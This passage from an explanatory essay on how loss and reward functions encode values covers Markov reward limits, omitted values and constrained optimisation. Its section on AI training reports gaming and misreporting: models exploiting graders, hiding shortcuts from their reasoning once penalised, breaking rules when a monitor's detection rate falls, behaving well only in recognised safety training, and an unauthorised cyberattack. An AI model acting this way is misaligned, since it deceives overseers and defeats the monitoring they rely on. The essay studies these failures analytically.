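Incomplete preferences are also hard to detect in the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots, because raters usually have to pick an answer. Benavoli and colleagues model a rater whose weights vary slightly from one choice to the next. Suppose the weight on honesty averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the remaining weight is on kindness. If one answer is better by 0.5 on both, the rater always picks it. If it is better by 5.5 on honesty and worse by 4.5 on kindness, its average advantage is also 0.5, but the rater picks it only 69% of the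 time. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat the other 31% of choices as mistakes. In their model, letting people decide is never the best option for an assistant that is certain what they want and thinks they make mistakes.

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that they permit foolish sequences of choices. The hospital could move from A+ to B and then from B to A. Neither move is to a worse policy, but the hospital would have lost free parking and gained nothing. Officials can avoid this by refusing any policy that is worse than one they have already given up. But this rule requires them to remember their earlier choices, and a standard loss for sequential decisions doesn't allow for that.

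### Decisions in sequence

In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes a series of decisions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. It learns a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each state. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, in his reward hypothesis, that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of these rewards. A reward is a loss with the sign changed, but it usually also has to be "Markov", meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

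*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a preference between prospects, each of which assigns probabilities to different histories. They proved that a Markov reward can represent the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms, the first four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

| Axiom | Requirement | Judgement that breaks it |
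|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equal | Neither hospital policy is better, and they aren't equal |
| Transitivity | The ranking has no cycles | Voorhoeve's verdicts |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change their order | Average quarantine may not exceed 20,000 days |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | No saving justifies any risk of death |
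| Temporal indifference | Adding a given first step multiplies the difference between any two futures by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Whoever bore the burden last week shouldn't bear it this week |

When all five hold, the value of a history is

value = reward for the first step + discount × value of the rest

The discount is the fixed factor in the last axiom. If a week of lockdown has a reward of −10 and the open week after it has a reward of 4, a discount of 0.9 makes the fortnight worth −10 + 0.9 × 4 = −6.4.

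The first town in this reference shows how a limit on an average breaks independence. Its limit of 20,000 quarantine days permits one week of quarantine (600 days in hospital, 14,000 in quarantine) but not two (550 and 28,000), so one week ranks higher. If a fair coin decides between one week and no quarantine, which leads to 1,000 days in hospital, the averages are 800 days in hospital and 7,000 in quarantine. If the coin decides between two weeks and no quarantine, the averages are 775 and 14,000. Both gambles are within the limit, so the one with two weeks now ranks higher because it has fewer days in hospital. The order has reversed, although both policies were mixed with the same alternative. This wouldn't happen if the limit had to hold however the coin landed.

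*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that designers who write down a reward should ask whether their goal meets the axioms. It gives incomparable values and risk aversion as examples of what the axioms exclude.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

A town needs a quarantine site for two weeks and can put it in the North or South district each week. It thinks each district should have the site for one week, in either order.

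If the reward depends only on the week and the district, the two acceptable plans together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair includes every district once in each week. The acceptable plans therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample of this form, in which an agent must take a different action in each of two states. It also describes a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

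The town can solve its problem by including last week's district in the current state and rewarding a change of district. But recording more history makes the state much larger. If each of ten districts had to host the site once before any hosted it twice, the state would need to distinguish up to 1,024 combinations of districts that had already hosted it.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples concerns a state that the agent never reaches. Two councils run the same voluntary vaccination campaign, and everybody agrees to take part. Only one council would have used force against anyone who refused. We may think better of the other, but the two receive identical rewards. More memory can't help, because their histories are identical too. Bowling and colleagues exclude such judgements by assuming that policies matter only through the histories they produce.

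These failures also occur in cases that weren't designed to produce them. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no matching reward. They also provide an efficient method that, for a known environment with finitely many states, finds a matching reward or shows that none exists. But two environments can each have a suitable reward even if no single reward works in both.

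*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies rules that combine several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed. It proves that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule's whole ranking of policies only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in trivial cases, this excludes lexical priority, maximin, constraints on an average, and counting how many targets a policy meets.

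The simplest example is maximin, which ranks policies by how well the worst-off group does. Suppose one policy gives 10 units of care to group A and none to group B, another does the reverse, and a third chooses between them by coin toss. The coin toss gives each group an expected 5 units, so maximin applied to expected care ranks it first. A single reward must value the coin toss at the average of the other two policies, so it can't rank the coin toss above both.

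The theorem is less restrictive if a designer only needs one particular policy to rank highest. A suitable reward then exists, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. But a designer who already knows the best policy has little need for an optimiser. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

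Prioritarian functions have a related problem. If the loss uses the square root of a person's lifetime total, the first unit of well-being adds 1 and the second adds 0.41. The reward for a unit of well-being today therefore depends on how much the person has already had. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a function over every possible history, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more.

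They also consider goals about what is possible, such as always being able to return to the starting point. A participant's right to withdraw from a medical trial is similar, because it matters that people can leave, whether or not anyone does. In a known environment, a designer could write a reward that penalises every state from which withdrawal is impossible. But no single reward of this kind works in all environments, since the same state may allow withdrawal in one and not in another.

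### What the alternatives recover and cost

A designer can instead keep two quantities separate and either limit one or give it priority. Three imaginary routes past a danger zone show how the results differ.

| Route | Length | Distance inside the danger zone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 km | 2 km |
| Detour | 14 km | 0.1 km |
| Long way round | 100 km | 0.09 km |

If each dangerous kilometre adds a penalty of 10, the loss is 30 for the direct route, 15 for the detour and 100.9 for the long way round, so the detour is best. Limiting the dangerous distance to 0.5 km also selects the detour. A limit of 2 km selects the direct route, and a limit of zero rules out all three. Lexical priority for safety selects the long way round, which is 86 km longer than the detour but has 10 metres less dangerous road. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the three methods on a similar problem with a completely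 safe path, where lexical priority looks much more attractive.

They also show that lexical priority keeps a useful feature of ordinary rewards: under mild conditions, some policy that never chooses at random is best from every starting state. Limits on averages can lack this feature. In the town with a limit of 20,000 quarantine days, a lottery with a 3/7 chance of two weeks and a 4/7 chance of one gives the fewest expected hospital days, but it might be hard to explain to residents. Lexical problems are still hard to compute, and Shakerinava and colleagues consider them appropriate only where the objectives can't be traded off.

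The order of priorities may also need more levels than its designers expect. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimises norm violations, then failures to comply with norms that its own actions have overridden, and considers reward last. This prevents simple ways of getting round the norms, but it can't handle cases where a second, fully compliant path leads to the same goal. A longer version adds two levels above reward, for reaching the goal and complying with norms. The simple version has the advantage that nobody needs to specify which states count as goals.

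A logical constraint can express norms about the order of events more directly. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a home-care robot that earns more reward for finishing its tasks quickly. The fastest order might conflict with the expectation that breakfast follows the shower and medicine follows breakfast, except on fasting days. Their method keeps the reward for the tasks but searches only among policies that satisfy a logical formula, which may require something to happen with at least a given probability. The method is guaranteed to find a policy that small changes can't improve, but not the best policy overall, and it doesn't yet handle conflicts between norms. Makarova and Abbas admit that choosing a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.51 can look arbitrary, though engineers often derive such thresholds from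 the failure rates of components.

Richer ways of specifying goals usually make optimisation harder. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 formalisms, including Markov rewards, temporal logic and rules for several objectives. None could express everything the others could and still be straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

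An optimiser can also return a set of acceptable options and leave the choice to people. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. They compared the rules on total deaths, regional differences in access and the distance that livers travelled, then removed any rule that another matched or beat on all three measures. Policymakers could choose among the rest without agreeing on how many deaths a given gain in regional fairness would justify. But hospitals need one rule to follow when a liver arrives, and whichever rule policymakers adopt will rank patients in a single order.

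## What an optimiser does to the values left out

A rule that compares liver-sharing schemes on deaths, regional access and distance leaves out other things that matter, such as how patients feel while they wait. If a value left out of a loss function competes for money, time or space with something the function includes, an optimiser can lower the loss by sacrificing the omitted value.

### Ten hours of nursing time

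Suppose a hospital ward has ten spare hours of nursing time a day. Nurses spend a hours on extra treatment and b hours keeping patients company, and the true value of those hours is

√a + √b

Because of the square roots, the first hour of either activity does more good than the fifth. The ward spends three hours on each and leaves four hours unused. It then installs scheduling software whose loss depends only on treatment, so more treatment always lowers the loss.

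| Stage | Treatment | Company | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| All unused hours go to treatment | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| One hour moves from company | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Two hours move | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Lowest loss | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The software does a lot of good at first, because the extra treatment uses otherwise unused time. After that, every extra hour of treatment means an hour less company. The last hour does more than twice as much damage as the previous two together. A manager who compared the ward with its starting point might not notice a problem until very late, because the true value stays above its starting value of 3.46 until company falls to about six minutes a day. The software does not search for the best schedule, which has five hours of each and a value of 4.47.

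Leaving a value out isn't always harmful. If volunteers kept the patients company, reducing that company would not improve the software's score. If nurses chatted with patients while changing their dressings, more treatment would bring more company. Similarly, in the Melbourne vaccination model at an R0 of 3.4, minimising total burden alone led to the same policy as giving nearly all the weight to infection inequality. The harm also depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were a + b, seven hours and three would be as good as ten and none.

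### The general result

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective counts only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but increasing it uses up some of a shared resource. The objective stays fixed, and the robot keeps going until its score is as high as the resource allows.

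If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise one in the objective. This doesn't necessarily leave the person worse off. If the ward had started with two hours of each activity, the true value would have been 2.83, so ten hours of treatment and no company would still be an improvement.

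A guaranteed loss requires two further conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which tends to happen when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of well-being, however low, there is some floor for the omitted attribute that would let the robot push well-being below that level. This holds whichever search method the robot uses and whichever attributes the designers include.

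Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends articles and videos. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers count only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

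Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none of them can fall below zero. The true value, the sum of all four, is 16. Using the spare capacity for revenue and engagement raises it to about 19.5. But the highest score comes from raising those two to about 7.1 each and reducing diversity and well-being to zero, which lowers the true value to 14.1.

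*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this problem to economists' earlier work on how to pay people whose actions an employer can't fully observe. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why a bonus for pupils' test scores can lead teachers to neglect whatever the tests don't cover.

Later work has examined how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Gao and colleagues (2022) studied reward models, which developers train on people's comparisons of chatbot answers. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. A chatbot then wrote several answers to each question, and a small model picked the one it scored highest. They found that the gain in the large model's score roughly followed the formula

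gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers are from what the chatbot would usually write, and α and β depend on the models. If α is 4 and β is 1, the gain is 3 when d is 1, peaks at 4 when d is 2, and is 0 when d is 4. Going twice as far as the peak therefore loses the whole gain. This is evidence that the rise and fall in the ward can also happen when the objective doesn't omit a particular attribute but is an imperfect copy of the true value.

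### Evidence from AI training

AI systems in training sometimes learn to raise their scores through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. A program might recognise the test cases and return the expected answers. Penalising shortcuts can hide them instead of preventing them. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 30 of 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them in its written reasoning. Its developer then penalises each shortcut it mentions. If the model still takes 30 but mentions only 5, the penalty falls by three-quarters, while the number of unmentioned shortcuts rises from 10 to 25.

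A penalty for shortcuts mentioned in a model's written reasoning falls if the model takes fewer shortcuts, but also if it stops writing about them. The penalty omits the value of open reasoning, which people rely on to notice shortcuts.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives when a monitor catches only some violations of a safety rule. Suppose an AI agent earns 6 points for finishing a task within the rules and 10 for finishing it by breaking them, with a penalty of 20 if the monitor detects the violation. At a 30% chance of detection, breaking the rules earns 4 points on average, so training favours following them. If the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor and the chance falls to 10%, breaking the rules earns 8 points on average, and training favours breaking them. A penalty of 50 would make following the rules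 the better option again, but only until the chance of detection fell below 8%.

Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe. Separate training in good behaviour may not help enough, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to respect the rules in only one of them. Baum offers this as an explanation of how a model that seems to understand its safety instructions could still carry out an unauthorised cyberattack, as happened in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Baum's argument identifies the behaviour that the rewards favour but does not establish how strongly real models respond to those rewards.

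Real models don't always take the shortcut. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which 100 Google DeepMind agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures under instructions not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and a quarter reported it.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is less reassuring if the tests miss shortcuts that a model doesn't mention. In the example with 100 tasks, someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would also see a large improvement.

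Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. With such measurements, a developer could identify which part of training produced a shortcut and remove that cause instead of penalising the shortcut's visible signs.

### Weighing afterwards or writing in

Epidemic modellers can build a model that only minimises disease and let people weigh other values afterwards, or they can write more values into the model. Zachreson and colleagues accept that the first approach can work, because officials and communities can compare the model's results with other information and with their own values.

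They still favour writing values in, because a crisis may not leave time for that discussion. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act before anyone understood how the virus spread, and they could easily overlook whatever the models left out. Zachreson and colleagues mention large falls in cancer screening and the migrant workers whom India's national lockdown displaced from the cities. A model that included such harms would at least have shown them to officials alongside the infection forecasts, though governments might still have made the same choices.

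Writing values into the objective creates difficulties of its own. It requires collecting detailed data about different groups, which raises ethical problems. Some harms may also appear years after the epidemic model stops, such as a death caused by a missed screening appointment. A badly chosen term can do damage too. The Melbourne optimiser, for example, withheld vaccine from the young to reduce inequality. Zachreson and colleagues don't think modellers should set the priorities themselves, so the priorities still need discussion. Officials would have to agree on them before the emergency, when they know less about what it will be like.

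How well people can weigh the omitted values afterwards depends on what the model shows them. Suppose advisers draw up three lockdown plans, all of which keep cancer clinics open. A model that counts only infections will then pick a plan that keeps them open. If an optimiser instead searches 10,000 plans, it may find one that closes the clinics and prevents a few more infections. Officials who see only that plan can reject it, but they don't know how many more infections the alternatives would allow.

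It would be more useful to show officials every plan that comes close to the lowest loss. If the ward's managers asked for all schedules within 10% of the maximum treatment time, they would see the one with nine hours of treatment and one of company. Choosing it would reduce treatment time, which the software counts, by a tenth and raise the true value from 3.16 to 4.00. Somebody still has to choose the 10%, and if officials have no time to look through the list, it is safer to write a value into the loss than to leave it for them to consider later.

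### What the remedies leave to a number

A hard constraint protects an omitted value by setting a minimum. If the ward must provide at least two hours of company, the software schedules eight hours of treatment and two of company, for a true value of 4.24. With a minimum of one hour the value is 4.00, and with five it is 4.47, so the result depends on the threshold. A constraint also protects only what its designers thought to include, so if they left out nurses' breaks, the software could still save time by having nurses skip them.

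It can be hard for an AI system to determine which constraints apply to a request. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, think a single score is appropriate when the goals are measurable, comparable, stable and open to legitimate trade-offs, as when a program has to pass a set of tests. They think the helpfulness of an answer shouldn't make an invasion of privacy acceptable. But someone who asks for a person's address may be sending a wedding invitation or stalking an ex-partner. Zhou and colleagues would let the system ask for clarification, refuse or pass the request to a human, but it still needs a threshold for how likely the harmful explanation must be before it does any of these.

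Another remedy is to limit the optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot does no harm in their model if it leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. In the ward, this means stopping at seven hours of treatment and three of company. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things. Designers would probably have to penalise changes to the world in general and choose the size of the penalty.

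People can also change the objective while the system runs. Once the ward reaches seven hours of treatment and three of company, another hour of company does more good than another hour of treatment, so the managers could tell the software to increase company until both have five. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under suitable conditions, repeating such changes while protecting the other attributes leads to the best possible state. The robot must not hinder the changes or alter the world faster than people can respond. If it might also waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The method therefore depends on how often people check, and it is least suitable for the kind of crisis that worries Zachreson and colleagues.

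In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit optimisation without listing what to protect. Her "quantiliser" picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary options instead of always choosing the top one. Suppose one of 1,000 ordinary plans would be a disaster, but it has the highest score because the loss omits the harm. An optimiser always chooses it. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% chooses it one time in ten, and one that picks from the top 10% chooses it one time in a hundred. A larger fraction is safer but usually gives worse results on the values the loss counts. A quantiliser helps only if ordinary plans are mostly safe.

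A scored rubric replaces one overall score with a list of criteria. Suppose developers train a chatbot to answer people with chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 2 for asking about medicines, 2 for explaining possible causes and 1 for a kind tone. This makes the values easier to inspect than a single score would. But an answer that does everything except mention the ambulance gets 5 points, the same as one that says only to call an ambulance. The developers could give the ambulance advice 10 points, but they would still be choosing a weight. The rubric also leaves things out. If it has no criterion for length, an answer can get full marks even when the advice to call an ambulance is in its ninth paragraph.

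Written principles can guide a model without anyone assigning points in advance. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Some of its rules are firm and work like constraints, but a model needs judgement to apply the broader principles.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that an instruction to be helpful and harmless can't determine which value comes first when the two conflict, so the model must still decide in each case. Keeping several separate objectives only postpones that choice until the system acts. A defender of principles could reply that judges also apply general standards without numerical weights, and that their decisions aren't arbitrary if they give reasons and treat similar cases alike. Current models don't yet meet that standard reliably, given how much their choices changed in the study by Libert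 and colleagues when only the wording of a dilemma changed.

Spizzirri's deeper worry is that a fixed set of principles will become out of date as AI systems change the world. A rule that an assistant must get consent may work well at first. If people later become attached to the assistant, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and their approval would still count as consent under the rule. Spizzirri thinks that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, but that more autonomous systems need principles that people keep revising.

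Training a model to follow written principles still involves numbers, however good the principles are. Developers can't adjust a model with a text alone, so a person or another model commonly grades how well each answer follows the principles, and training favours the answers with the highest grades. If the grader can't distinguish a caring answer from one that only sounds caring, both can get the same grade.
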